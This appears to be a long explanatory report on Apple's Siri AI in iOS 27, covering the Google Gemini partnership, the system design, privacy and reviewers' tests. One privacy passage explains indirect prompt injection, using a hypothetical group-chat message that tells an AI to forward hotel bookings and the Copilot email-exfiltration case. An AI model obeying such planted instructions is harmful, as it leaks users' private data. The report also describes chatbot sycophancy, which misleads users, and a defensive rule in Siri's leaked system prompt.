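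*Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to supply the models because it wanted to pursue its own devices with Ive. Altman had earlier hoped to earn billions of dollars from Apple. But the partnership that put ChatGPT into Siri disappointed OpenAI, which considered sending Apple a notice for breach of contract, Gurman reported. The Financial Times account makes OpenAI look good, since a company that lost a contract would rather say it had withdrawn. Still, the account is consistent with the $6.5 billion OpenAI had just spent on a hardware company, because few businesses would want to improve a product they hoped to replace.

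That left Google. On November 5, 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) reported that Apple and Google were finalizing an agreement for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters. They announced the agreement on January 12, 2026, in a joint statement published by Google (2026). The statement describes a "multi-year collaboration" in which the next Apple Foundation Models would be based on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology. Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute.

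The statement says Apple chose Google because, "after careful evaluation", it had found that Google offered "the most capable foundation" for Apple's models. Nusca (2026), in *Apple will use Google Gemini to power Siri*, read this as a painful admission about Apple's own AI. The companies mentioned neither the price nor the other candidates. Apple may well have thought Gemini was the best model it could get, but if Gurman and the Financial Times are right, one competitor had asked for too much and another had dropped out. That would explain the choice even if Claude had done slightly better in Apple's tests.

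Bloomberg's unnamed sources put the price at about $1 billion a year, but that figure was apparently for the model planned for the iOS 26.4 version of Siri, which Apple never released. It isn't publicly known whether Apple pays the same price for the model behind the Siri now available.

Google probably pays Apple about twenty times as much for search as Apple pays Google for AI, so the cost of a model was no obstacle to a chatbot. Their joint statement promises "a more personalized Siri coming this year" but doesn't mention a chatbot. Apple would have needed a better model for the personalized Siri even without a chatbot.

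### Whether Apple had to build its own

More than 800 million people a week used ChatGPT by October 2025, so demand for chatbots was clearly large, but people didn't necessarily want one from Apple. Someone hosting a dinner could plan the menu in the ChatGPT app, buy the ingredients with Apple Pay and still choose an iPhone as their next phone.

The conclusion that Apple had to build a chatbot also assumes that Apple would lose customers or income if people kept using other companies' chatbots on their iPhones, and that its own chatbot would prevent this. The usage figures can't support either assumption. Web search is a counterexample, because Google's search engine is at least as popular as any chatbot and Apple has earned many billions of dollars by not competing with it. Cue testified that Apple was "happy to partner" in fields where it had little expertise.

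Chatbots may be more dangerous to Apple than search engines. A search engine sends people on to websites and apps, whereas a chatbot can complete more of a task itself. At the conference where it announced 800 million weekly users, OpenAI also introduced apps that people use inside ChatGPT. If people eventually shop, book trips and write documents there, they will need the App Store less and will be able to do these things on any phone that runs ChatGPT. The announcement came while Apple was probably settling on a chatbot, but no one has reported that it affected the decision.

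Apple's experience with its suppliers better supports the idea that it needed its own chatbot. By the end of 2025, OpenAI provided the only chatbot inside Siri, was unhappy with the arrangement, and was building devices to compete with Apple's. That could worry an executive who didn't believe iPhone owners were about to leave. Apple could have reduced the risk by offering Gemini next to ChatGPT, as Federighi had suggested in 2024. The head of Google had testified in spring 2025 that the companies were working on such a deal. Instead, Apple bought Google's technology and put it under Siri's name. Apple still depends on a company that makes competing phones, but it could later change the model without asking its customers to change chatbots.

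## How the Siri released in iOS 27 works

Apple developed the models behind Siri AI with Google but built most of the software around them on its own. That software finds a person's messages, reads the screen and carries out actions in apps. Siri AI is available on the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Vision Pro. The iPhone must be a 15 Pro, a 15 Pro Max, or an iPhone 16 or later.

### Starting and resuming a conversation

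People can still start Siri by saying "Hey Siri" or pressing the iPhone's side button. In June, Apple announced that they can also swipe down from the Dynamic Island, the black oval at the top of the screen. On the iPad and Mac, Siri is also part of Spotlight, the search tool. Mac users can press Command and the space bar and type a question in the search box, as MacRumors' *Rich Siri Conversations in macOS 27 Can Be Started in Spotlight* (2026) describes. They can also control-click an image, a file or some text and ask Siri about it. The Camera app has a Siri mode for questions about whatever is in front of the phone, such as the nutritional value of a plate of food.

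Users can ask follow-up questions about almost any answer, by voice or by typing. The new Siri app saves these conversations and syncs them through iCloud, so someone can start one on a Mac and continue it on an iPhone. The app has a text field, a way to attach images and files, and a menu of past conversations (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). Before the release, EMARKETER's *Siri's privacy-first AI upgrade gives Apple a trust advantage* cited a Bloomberg report that users would be able to set chats to be deleted after 30 days, after a year or never.

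ChatGPT is still available, though Siri is the default. In the June test version, Mendes could choose ChatGPT from the start by holding a finger on the text field and tapping "Ask…", whereas under the 2024 arrangement Siri suggested the hand-off and asked for permission. Apple's privacy notice of September 14 refers to "Apple Intelligence extensions" and doesn't name ChatGPT, so the company may have left room for other chatbots.

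### A question about a potluck

On June 8, Mike Rockwell demonstrated Siri AI to reporters. He asked it what everyone was bringing to an upcoming potluck lunch, and Siri collected the answer from separate text messages and showed it on the screen. When he asked which drinks would pair well with the food, it searched the web. He then swiped down to enlarge the window, and the conversation opened in the Siri app, Tom's Guide reported.

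Apple's executives explained the system in general terms that day, but the published accounts don't identify the model that answered Rockwell's two questions. Siri first turns speech into text, according to TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that's profoundly more capable'* (2026). The text then goes to the System Orchestrator, a program that gathers the information a model will need and chooses which model to use.

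Rockwell's first question was about his messages. To search them, the orchestrator uses the Spotlight Semantic Index, which matches the owner's content by meaning. If a colleague had written "I'll make my lasagna", a keyword search for "potluck" or "bringing" would miss the message, but a search by meaning could find it.

The orchestrator then builds a prompt, the text that a language model receives. For the potluck, the prompt would contain the question and the relevant messages, and the model would list who has promised which dish. If the question is easy, a model on the device can do this. Otherwise the orchestrator sends the prompt to a larger model on Private Cloud Compute. Apple says the system picks out the data needed for the request, so the server should receive a few messages about the potluck, not the owner's entire message history.

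The question about drinks requires general knowledge. For current events and other facts about the world, Siri uses Apple's World Knowledge Service, which Federighi said the company had built over many years, according to the transcript in 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI*. Siri's model bases its answer on what the service returns. The model also needs the list of dishes from the first answer, because "the food" refers to those dishes.

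Rockwell asked only for information, but the potluck example in Apple's announcement ends with Siri saving a recipe in Notes. This example also uses the two remaining parts of the system. The orchestrator passes along the text message on the screen, so the user doesn't have to explain the invitation. Siri then saves the recipe through the App Toolbox, a collection of actions that apps make available.

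A keynote presenter had Siri combine all of these steps. It fetched the World Cup schedule from the web, suggested food from the two countries in a match, found a mention of coconut cookies in the presenter's messages, and drafted an invitation for a group chat, according to Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*.

| Part | What it does | Where it runs |
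|---|---|---|
| System Orchestrator | Gathers information, builds the prompt, chooses the model | Device |
| Spotlight Semantic Index | Finds personal content | Device |
| On-screen context | Supplies what the user is looking at | Device |
| App Toolbox | Carries out actions in apps | Device |
| AFM 3 Core | Handles simpler requests | Device |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Handles more requests, plus speech and images | Newer devices |
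| AFM 3 Cloud | Handles most requests that need a server | Apple's own servers |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Creates and edits images | Apple's own servers |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Handles complex reasoning and tasks with several actions | Nvidia chips in Google's data centers |
| World Knowledge Service | Supplies current facts | Online |

AFM stands for Apple Foundation Models, and the 3 for their third generation.

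Siri AI is "primarily request based today", Rockwell said, according to Stuff, though its design would let Apple extend it. He contrasted it with an agent, a program that takes in information, makes decisions and acts on them in a loop. If a colleague dropped out of the potluck, Rockwell would probably have to ask Siri again to get a new list.

### The models on the phone

AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters and uses all of them for every request. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, which is difficult to fit on a phone because a language model normally has to stay in working memory while it runs. At one byte per parameter, the larger model would need 20 gigabytes, but an iPad with 12 gigabytes of memory can run it. Apple compresses its models, so the real size is smaller, but other apps need memory too.

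Apple therefore keeps the full model in flash memory, where the phone stores photos and apps, and loads only part of it. According to Apple's technical overview, the model uses between 1 and 4 billion parameters at a time, depending on the request. Many large models already use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, but they select new ones for every token (a word or piece of a word), and flash memory is too slow for that. Core Advanced reads the whole request first and selects a set of parameters to suit it. Subramanya told reporters that the model "locks them in for the entire request", but according to the overview it sometimes selects new ones during a long answer. Some parameters stay loaded for all requests, so the phone has less data to move.

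In June, Apple listed the iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro and iPhone 17 Pro Max as the only iPhones that could run Core Advanced. The model gives them more expressive Siri voices and more accurate dictation. The iPhone 15 Pro and iPhone 16 also get Siri AI, but they have only the smaller model, so they probably send more requests to a server.

Apple had its own graders compare pairs of answers from the new models and their predecessors. The graders preferred AFM 3 Core on 45.6% of text prompts and the 2025 model on 23.3%, with no preference on the rest. They preferred AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7% of prompts and the old server model on 8.7%. Overall satisfaction was about 10% higher with AFM 3 Cloud Pro than with AFM 3 Cloud.

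These results are good evidence that Apple's models improved in a year. They don't show how the models compare with those behind ChatGPT or Google's Gemini chatbot, because Apple tested no competitors' models. Subramanya said the quality of Cloud Pro was "similar to Gemini frontier models", meaning Google's most advanced, but the technical overview gives no figures for that comparison. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, a review of the September release, Viticci (2026) found the models well behind the best available. He thought Siri's advantages were that it comes with the device, has information about the owner, and can use the owner's apps.

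### Why the old Siri could not do this

Adding to the old Siri's preset commands was slow. In a 2023 New York Times interview cited by Cult of Mac, former Apple engineer John Burkey said Siri relied on a large database of words and could not handle a request containing a word that wasn't in it. Adding a few phrases could mean rebuilding the entire database, which took up to six weeks, and a more complex feature such as a new search tool could take nearly a year.

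If Apple had added a command for "What is everyone bringing?", it would have needed separate commands for related questions, such as whether anyone had promised a dessert or who hadn't answered yet. Answering the question would also have been harder than recognizing it, because Siri would have had to extract the dishes from messages that people had written in any way they liked, including jokes, changes of mind and photos of food.

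To answer the question about drinks, Siri has to keep track of the earlier conversation. Nikola Mrkšić, a former Siri researcher, explained in Tom's Guide's *Why Siri never worked like ChatGPT* that the old Siri lost track of follow-up questions because Apple had built it for a very different era of AI. It could carry a command's details over to the next request, which was enough to change a timer, but no timer or weather command has a place for a list of seven dishes and the people bringing them. A language model doesn't need such a place because the orchestrator can include the earlier exchange in the next prompt as ordinary text.

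Apple first tried to combine the two designs. Reece (2025), a blogger commenting on Bloomberg's account of an Apple staff meeting, wrote that Apple had added language-model functions to Siri's existing commands, and that this hybrid did not work well. This supports the guess that the old command system still handled some requests in V1, the version Apple abandoned in 2025.

The new Siri can understand a request in almost any wording, but like the old one, it can only carry out actions that someone has provided for. Other companies' apps provide these actions through app intents, which also let people search an app's content in Spotlight, as Apple tells developers. If a recipe app's developer hasn't added app intents, Siri may suggest a lasagna recipe but be unable to save it in that app. Apple's potluck example ends in Notes, whose actions Apple controls.

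### Google's part

"Gemini" has caused some confusion, because Google uses the name for both its AI models and its assistant, as 9to5Mac points out. Siri AI draws on the models but not the assistant. Federighi told reporters on June 8 that "the amount of the Google Assistant we use is none." He said Apple did not use:

- the Gemini app or any of its code on the iPhone
- the models that Google offers to its own customers
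- the systems through which Google delivers those models
- Google Search as the source of Siri's knowledge

Google helped build all five of Apple's models. Federighi showed a diagram of the system that used one color for Apple's own work and another for joint work with Google. Ulanoff reported for TechRadar that every model was in the joint color, while most of the software above the models was Apple's alone.

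Apple says it trained the models on TPUs, Google's AI chips. It started from what it calls a "common initial foundation" and then specialized each model for its job. Subramanya also said that Apple had refined the four models other than Cloud Pro with outputs from Google's most advanced Gemini models, a method known as distillation. In distillation, a powerful model answers many questions, and developers train another model, usually a smaller one, to give similar answers. The second model can learn a lot this way without containing any part of the first.

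MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) concluded that Google contributed through distillation and that Apple did not adopt Gemini wholesale. That is a fair reading for the four smaller models, but it leaves open whether the common foundation was a model that Apple trained from scratch or one that Google supplied.

The conclusion is less certain for Cloud Pro. Subramanya did not include it among the models refined with Gemini's outputs, and he compared its quality with Gemini's. Apple and Google had also said in their joint statement in January that the next Apple models would be based on Gemini models. The simplest explanation, which Apple has not confirmed, is that Cloud Pro is an adapted Gemini model. Federighi's statement would still be true, since a version made for Apple is not one that Google offers to its customers.

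Google also provides the data centers for Cloud Pro. The other two server models run on Apple's chips in Apple's data centers, as all of Private Cloud Compute did until 2026. Apple wanted Nvidia's latest processors for Cloud Pro, so it worked with Google and Nvidia to extend Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers. Nvidia identifies these processors as its Blackwell GPUs. InfoQ (2026) described the change as an expansion rather than a migration, because Apple's servers continue to run alongside Google's. Siri therefore handles some of its hardest requests on Google's computers, but Google's assistant has no part in answering them.

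### Privacy claims that outsiders can check

Apple's privacy promise for Private Cloud Compute is harder to keep in another company's building, because that company's staff could in principle tamper with the machines.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company tries to prevent this. The Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors support confidential computing, which isolates a program's data from the rest of the machine, including the operator's software. A Google security chip called Titan helps verify the hardware. An iPhone sends a request only after the server has proved cryptographically that it is running software Apple has approved. For the parts that could do the most damage if compromised, the proof relies on security hardware from at least two independent companies, so an attacker would have to break more than one company's hardware.

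Apple also keeps a record of every Google machine in the system. It can add entries but can't secretly change or remove old ones. The record is meant to stop someone from slipping in an altered server during manufacture or delivery.

Security researchers can check parts of this design. Apple says it will publish all the software that runs on the servers, in the binary form the machines execute, and provide tools for studying it. Researchers in its bounty program, which pays people who report security flaws, are to get access to working servers set up for research. Google Cloud says the software that manages its host machines is open source. Researchers could use these materials to look for code that stores requests, or to confirm that an iPhone refuses to connect to a server running unapproved software.

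Researchers could not do all of this right away. Apple said in June that it would add protections gradually over a summer preview period, and that it would release an updated security guide and details of the research program later in 2026. Scientific American pointed out that, at that stage, people largely had to take Apple's word that its arrangement with Google was secure. It quoted Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher at the University of Michigan, who welcomed Apple's openness but noted that "consumers often lack the expertise to inspect code."

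Ordinary users can make a simpler check by turning on the Apple Intelligence Report under Privacy & Security in the iPhone's settings. They can choose a period for it to cover and later export a file that lists the device's requests to Private Cloud Compute and to extensions. If Rockwell had turned it on before his demonstration, he could have found out whether his question about the potluck had left the phone. But the report comes from Apple's own software, and it can't prove that a server deleted the messages afterward.

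According to the September privacy notice, Apple may record the approximate size of a request and its answer, which features the request used, and how long it took. The notice says these records include nothing about the content, and Apple can't link them to a person's account.

Siri's ability to act on the phone creates another danger, which inspecting the servers can't rule out. A language model receives the user's request and the text of other people's messages in the same prompt, and it can mistake something in a message for an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Suppose a stranger joins the potluck's group chat and writes a message telling any AI that reads it to forward the owner's hotel bookings. If Siri followed that instruction, it could leak the bookings even if they had never left Apple's secure system before.

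In 2025, the firm Aim Security found this weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. A single email could make Copilot leak private data when the recipient later asked it about something unrelated. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it. Scientific American quotes Willison's term, the "lethal trifecta," for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. Siri AI has all three, and so would any assistant that delivered what Apple promised in 2024. Apple may have good defenses against such attacks, but they would have to be in the orchestrator, the models and the App Toolbox, not only in the data center.

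### The January forecasts

Gurman's January report on Campos made enough specific predictions to compare with the product.

| January 2026 forecast | What Apple did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A new Siri in iOS 26.4, then a chatbot version in iOS 27 | Released only the iOS 27 version | First part wrong, second borne out |
| Typed and spoken conversation | Offered both | Borne out |
| Answers from the web and from personal files | Offered both | Borne out |
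| No separate Siri app for customers | Released a Siri app | Wrong |
| Possible use of Google's servers | Used them for Cloud Pro | Borne out |
| Google's TPUs in those servers | Used Nvidia GPUs | Wrong |
| Quality comparable to Gemini 3 | Claimed similar quality, without figures | Unknown |
| Possibly a tightly limited memory | Saved conversations; other limits unclear | Unknown |
| Spotlight might disappear | Kept Spotlight and put Siri in it | Wrong |
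| Image generation | Included an image model | Borne out |

The separate app is the clearest mistake, because Gurman had ruled it out without qualification, though Bloomberg corrected this before the announcement.

He was more cautious about the servers. Apple did end up using Google's data centers, but with another company's processors. Google's TPUs helped train the models and its Titan chip helps protect the servers, but neither runs the model that answers questions in Siri AI.

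The forecast about Spotlight, a guess about what Campos would make possible, was nearly the opposite of what happened. Spotlight is now one of the main ways to reach Siri on a Mac, and Siri relies on Spotlight's index to find any personal information.

Memory is harder to judge because the word can mean two things. Siri AI keeps old conversations, which a user can reopen. The limits that Apple was considering in January were on using details from one conversation in another, such as an allergy the user mentioned months earlier. Shortly before the June announcement, heise online's *New chatbot Siri* still expected a limited memory, but Apple didn't say in the announcement how much Siri carries over between conversations. Siri may need this kind of memory less than ChatGPT does, since it can search for the original message about the allergy.

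Image generation counts as confirmed because TechRadar lists the image model among those the orchestrator can call, though Apple mostly presents the feature as part of Image Playground. Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) says image generation has a daily limit because it depends on large server models. Most paid iCloud+ plans raise the limit.

Gurman's figure of 1.2 trillion parameters was for the iOS 26.4 model, so it does not belong in the comparison. Scientific American later cited Bloomberg for the same figure when it described the largest of the new models. That may be right if Apple kept the model and renamed it, but Apple has published sizes only for the two models that run on its devices.

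## Whether the new Siri is a chatbot and Apple reversed itself

In *Apple to revamp Siri as built-in iPhone, Mac chatbot*, Gurman (2026) called Apple's embrace of chatbots "a strategic shift". MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Explains Why Apple Pivoted to a Siri Chatbot App* (2026) called the new Siri app an "apparent about-face". At a question session after the June 2026 keynote, Federighi was asked how the app fitted with what he had said a year before. According to 9to5Mac, he answered that Apple did not regard Siri as a separate chatbot, "an unintegrated place you go and chit-chat". Tom's Guide reported that he and his colleagues insisted Apple's focus had not changed.

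People in this dispute largely agree on what Siri now does but disagree about what counts as a chatbot and what Apple had ruled out in 2025.

### Three features of a chatbot

A chatbot, in the ordinary sense, can hold a conversation and take open-ended questions. In his answer, Federighi adds a third feature, a separate place where people go to chat.

| | Sustained conversation | Open-ended questions | Separate place |
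|---|---|---|---|
| Siri in 2024 | A little | Few | No |
| Siri's hand-off to ChatGPT | A little | Yes | No |
| Siri AI, called from within an app | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Siri app | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 2024 Siri kept some context between requests and had a lot of information about Apple's products, but Gurman wrote that it still lacked "a chat-like feel". It could pass open-ended questions to ChatGPT, though its requests for permission made a long exchange awkward.

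Siri AI has the first two features even when the user doesn't open the Siri app. MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy* describes an example from a month of testing. The columnist wanted to drive home from Gaeta to Rome but disliked the mountain roads that Apple Maps proposed. Without leaving Maps, the columnist swiped down, typed a complaint in a mix of English and Italian, and asked for a way to stay on the motorway. Siri suggested going a little further south and joining it at Cassino or Capua, and Cassino worked well.

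The Siri app gives people a separate place to use Siri. According to MacStories, it "behaves like a traditional chatbot app", with threads that people can reopen, rename and pin.

Integration is a poor test of whether something is a chatbot. Federighi could argue that even the Siri app isn't one because it isn't "unintegrated", since a conversation that starts in the Camera can continue in the app. But Anthropic's chatbot Claude also works with Apple's Reminders app, though less flexibly than Siri, according to MacStories. Under a strict version of Federighi's definition, Apple could never build a chatbot, because it would always connect its own assistant to the rest of the phone.

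Gurman used "chatbot" in its ordinary sense. He called the Siri planned for iOS 26.4 a "non-chatbot update" and Campos the "true chatbot", even though he then believed customers would get no separate app for Campos. By that standard, Siri AI is a chatbot and would still be one without its app.

### The statements of June 2025 and June 2026

The 2025 quotations in this table come from Spoonauer and Stern. The 2026 quotations come from Federighi's answer at the question session, except "meet them where they're at", which Joswiak said in an interview that week.

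| | June 2025 | June 2026 | The 2025 claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | "within reach whenever you need it" | "deeply integrated into your experience" | Holds |
| Going to the user | "meet people where they are" | "meet them where they're at" | Holds |
| An app | "There's no app on intelligence" | "And so we have a Siri app" | Doesn't hold |
| A destination | "isn't a destination for us" | An app to "launch, and get back to" | Doesn't hold |
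| A chatbot | "not to create another chatbot" | "not as a separate chatbot" | Narrower |
| Who provides the chat | "access to one through ChatGPT" | Siri by default, ChatGPT as an option | Doesn't hold |

Apple's claims about integration have held up well. Users can ask Siri about a route in Maps, or for help with a document they're editing, without leaving the app.

Apple describes Siri AI as "powered by Apple Intelligence", so the Siri app is a place where people go to use Apple Intelligence. Apple could defend Joswiak's 2025 "no app" claim on a technicality, because he was talking about Apple Intelligence and there is still no app of that name.

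Federighi told Stern in 2025 that Apple's goal was not to create another chatbot. In 2026 he denied only that Siri was a "separate" chatbot, which leaves room for it to be an integrated one. In the 2025 interview he also said that Apple was "100% not thinking" of a chatbot as what Apple Intelligence was, or as the future of its platform. That is the remark hardest to reconcile with Siri AI, although he was defending Apple's earlier marketing at the time, and wasn't promising anything about later products.

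### Federighi's explanation of the app

Federighi said Apple made the app because people might want to continue a chat or refer back to it. Apple "did go back and forth" on how they should find it again, and chose an app because a home screen icon was "the most natural affordance" on its devices, meaning the most obvious cue to what a person can do. He added that the app "just re-embodies those capabilities of that core system experience".

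The need he described is real. One evening in Gaeta, the columnist photographed a large ship with Siri's camera mode, and Siri identified it as the Palinuro, a training vessel of the Italian Navy. The columnist asked some follow-up questions on the spot and later found the chat in the Siri app and asked about the ship's history.

But the explanation covers only half of what the app does. Apple says people can open it to revisit a past conversation "or kick off a new one", which a list of old chats would not have needed. An app that people can open to start chatting is the kind of destination Apple's executives had said they were avoiding.

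The internal debate Federighi described was about how people should get back to a chat, so Apple must have already decided that Siri would hold chats. He did not say when or why it decided this, and he did not mention customer demand or competitors' apps. He called the conversations chats, and Apple also writes that people can "start chatting with Siri on Mac".

### The line against companionship

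That same week, Laurie Segall of the show Mostly Human asked Federighi and Joswiak whether people could have the new Siri as a romantic partner. "Siri's 100 percent not into that," Federighi said, according to iDrop News' *Apple’s Line in the Sand*. MacRumors' *Apple's Craig Federighi* quotes him complaining that many chatbots are "really focused on engagement", and on sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. He said they might encourage people to reveal things about themselves and use what they reveal to establish a connection.

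Joswiak gave a commercial reason. He said other companies make their money by keeping people inside an app, and added, "That's not us." Apple wanted Siri to answer concisely and let the user decide whether to continue. Tom's Guide reported that Rockwell promised at the question session that Apple would not notice someone liked Thai food and then show them an ad for it.

Rockwell's promise rules out only ads from Apple that are based on what Siri learns about a person. Macworld's *Apple is right. Technology needs to disappear* (2026) mostly sides with Apple, on the ground that the company's business doesn't depend on people looking at ads, but calls Apple's interest in advertising "growing and worrying".

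Joswiak's argument is reasonable but incomplete. Apple has less reason to prolong conversations than a company that sells ads, since it gains little if someone talks to Siri for three hours instead of three minutes. But it has plenty of reason to encourage people to rely on Siri every day, because they can't take Siri with them to another company's phone. Federighi had hoped in 2025 that Siri would become "indispensable".

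Macworld traces the objection to engagement back to Screen Time, a 2018 feature that lets people limit their use of apps, and to the iPhone's Focus modes, which hold back distracting notifications. When Screen Time came out, Tim Cook admitted that he had been spending more time on his phone than he should.

The refusal of romance was firmer than anything Federighi had said about emotional uses of AI in the 2025 interviews. He had said then that it was reasonable to use a chatbot as a therapist, and left open whether Apple would eventually support such uses. The two positions don't contradict each other, because therapy and romance are different uses.

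In January, The Information expected the new Siri to "provide emotional support", according to MacRumors' *Google Gemini-Powered Siri Will Reportedly Have These 7 New Features* (2026). 9to5Mac's *8+ new iPhone features coming soon, thanks to Google Gemini* adds that this meant better support for a user who reported "feeling lonely or disheartened". Apple may have changed this plan by June, or it may see no conflict between comforting a lonely person and refusing to act as a romantic partner. iDrop News wrote that Siri was not "a shoulder to cry on", but that phrase is the writer's own and goes further than Federighi's quoted words.

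### Evidence that Siri behaves this way

Part of Siri's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a language model before a conversation begins, has leaked. Cassinelli's *Read The Siri AI System Prompt For Yourself* reproduces the opening, which includes the sentence "You are software; you do not experience emotions or have a physical body". It also tells Siri to keep its own voice whatever the user's tone, and to reject attempts to redefine its instructions in conversation. Notebookcheck's *Apple’s new Siri was explicitly commanded to prevent AI identity and bias* (2026) reports the same sentence from the analyst Max Weinbach, who was testing the beta. If the prompt is genuine, it is good evidence of what Apple wants, but a model doesn't always follow its instructions.

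MacRumors' *Siri AI Might Tell You to Take Breaks* (2026) reported that the first beta of iOS 27 also contained text for a reminder to take a break. The reminder would tell people how many hours they had been in a conversation and that Siri "is not a person". This supports Apple's claim that it doesn't want people to get attached. But it also suggests that Apple expects some people to talk to Siri for hours, which fits poorly with Federighi's description of it as a tool "you use in the moment". The text doesn't show that Apple ever turned the reminder on. MacRumors also notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have taken similar precautions.

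For *Apple’s new Siri AI knows when to shut up* in The Verge, Peters (2026) put the same four questions to Siri AI, Gemini and ChatGPT, using their default personalities. Gemini ended three of its four answers with a question to the user, which can keep a conversation going. ChatGPT asked one question, to find out what Peters meant, and Siri asked none.

Siri did less well on two questions about friendship and love. It was the only one of the three assistants that gave no hint of being a machine, despite the instruction in its prompt. When Peters asked "Can you be my friend?", Siri replied, "I'll be your friend, in fair weather and foul." ChatGPT also agreed, but warned that it was no replacement for real-life friendship. When he asked whether it loved him, Siri answered, "I think you're pretty great," while the other two explained that they don't experience love as people do. Peters nevertheless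 found Siri "ice cold", and its answers were short.

In Tom's Guide's *Siri AI will shoot down any attempts to try and date it*, a reporter asked more directly for a relationship. Siri refused bluntly, Claude refused more gently, and ChatGPT offered friendly conversation but said it couldn't be anyone's girlfriend. So Federighi's contrast with other chatbots holds better for tone than for willingness to be a romantic partner, at least for these two. In a harsher case that Android Authority found on Reddit, a beta user tried to get Siri to discuss an explicit image, and Siri said it was ending the conversation and locked the thread. That reflects a limit on sexual content, which many chatbots have, and has little to do with attachment.

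Longer use gives a similar impression. After nearly two months of use, Christoffel (2026) wrote in *iOS 27’s Siri gets one thing very right* that Siri didn't pretend to be human and regularly reminded him it was an AI. iDrop News' *Siri Finally Grows Up* found its answers concise and free of Gemini's flattery. Six Colors' *Siri won’t be your AI girlfriend* (2026) mostly agreed, though its writer had occasionally seen Siri use typical chatbot language.

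All of these people tested beta versions, and none of them seems to have been lonely and looking for company. In June, Apple published results for its graders' preferences, overall satisfaction and how well the models followed instructions, but none for flattery or emotional attachment. A proper test would spend weeks following long conversations with people who want a companion, and would compare Siri with its rivals. Until someone does that, TechRadar's *‘Siri’s not up for that’* (2026) is right that it "remains to be seen" how closely Siri keeps to these principles.

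### Reversal or continuity

One can argue that Apple reversed itself without calling the new Siri a chatbot. In June 2025, iPhone users who wanted a long, open-ended conversation with an AI had to use another company's product, and Apple's executives defended that as a deliberate choice. Apple now offers those conversations itself, makes Siri the default, and has put a Siri app on the home screen. MacStories expects this to be a serious threat to OpenAI among free ChatGPT users, because they will have less reason to open "a siloed chatbot".

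Apple's earlier objections support the view that it didn't reverse itself. In 2025, Federighi complained about sending people away from what they were doing, but he spoke well of brainstorming with a chatbot. Siri AI mostly avoids the problem he described. The columnist used it to identify the Palinuro in about five seconds, compared with 20 to 30 for opening ChatGPT, uploading a photo and asking. If Bloomberg's sources were right, Apple had also been working on a more conversational Siri since 2024, so the 2026 product completed a project that was already under way when Federighi gave his interviews.

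This is a good defence of the Siri that people call up inside Maps or the Camera. There, the disagreement is almost entirely about words, since Gurman would call it a chatbot and Federighi would call the same thing an "integral, conversational tool". The defence is weaker for the app, and it doesn't explain why Apple stopped relying on ChatGPT for open-ended conversation. On those two points, Apple did the opposite of what its executives had defended a year earlier. But it would be unfair to accuse them of breaking a promise, because they had hedged in 2025 with "primary" and "at this time".

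## Tests and use of the new Siri since its release

The new Siri differs from the old one mainly in that it can hold a conversation and can find and use much of what is on the phone. Reviewers have now used it long enough to suggest which of these abilities helps people more. Many wrote their reviews in the summer of 2026, using preview versions of iOS 27 while Apple was still fixing bugs. Tests since September 14 are better evidence about the version customers received, though Apple labels that version of Siri AI a beta too.

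### Pogue's 125 requests

The technology writer David Pogue used the previews all summer, "growing more and more excited". He then gave the final version 125 requests, including one for his driver's license number and one for a list of people still waiting for something from him. Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026) quotes his verdict that the new Siri is "a life changer" and replaces most Google searches and most ChatGPT or Claude conversations. Jason Snell, who wrote the post, agreed that Siri AI "really works". He thought the few failures showed what Apple should work on, especially connecting Siri to more apps, including Health.

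Snell doesn't say how many of the 125 requests succeeded. A success rate would depend heavily on the choice of requests, and after a summer of practice, Pogue probably had a good idea of what Siri could do.

Pogue (2026) followed this up in *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* with a log of the 14 requests he made to Siri over about 24 hours, during which he flew from New York to a festival in Austin. The requests fall into three groups.

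| Kind of request | Requests | Example | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own data | 7 | His hotel loyalty number | 1 |
| General facts and places | 4 | The date of a university's family weekend | 1 |
| Actions | 3 | Sending a photo to his wife | 0 |

Siri could not find a photo of Pogue with Tim Cook, whom Pogue had never named in his photo library. When Pogue asked for the closest food of any kind, Siri directed him to a vending machine inside a locked federal building.

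Half of Pogue's requests needed his personal data, and none took more than a turn or two. He wrote that he had largely stopped opening apps. That day, at least, he used Siri much as people use a voice assistant, for quick answers and small jobs, but for many more of them than the old Siri could have handled.

He deliberately picked a hectic day to show Siri's potential, so the log is not a fair sample. Even if it were, two failures in 14 requests would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 2% to 43%. One reviewer can show that Siri can do a task, or that it sometimes fails at one. How often it works for other people also depends on their phones, their apps and how many years of email they have kept. Measuring that would require many owners to make the same requests and someone else to judge the answers.

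In TechRadar's *I finally got Siri AI on my iPhone*, published on September 18, Graham Barlow gave the released version five jobs that he normally gives to ChatGPT's voice mode. Before the update, he wrote, Siri had responded to almost anything interesting by offering to ask ChatGPT. He had not expected the new version "to be this good", and he has started using Siri again. Barlow had only had Siri AI since the day before, so this is a first impression, but he already had a chatbot he liked.

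### Finding things on the phone

Siri's most striking successes, both in the previews and since the release, involve personal data. In *Siri Successes and Failures*, the podcaster podfeet (2026) describes recording a video about an app called Blip and vaguely remembering a donation to its makers. Within a second or two, Siri found a thank-you email from July 2025 and a completed reminder to make the donation.

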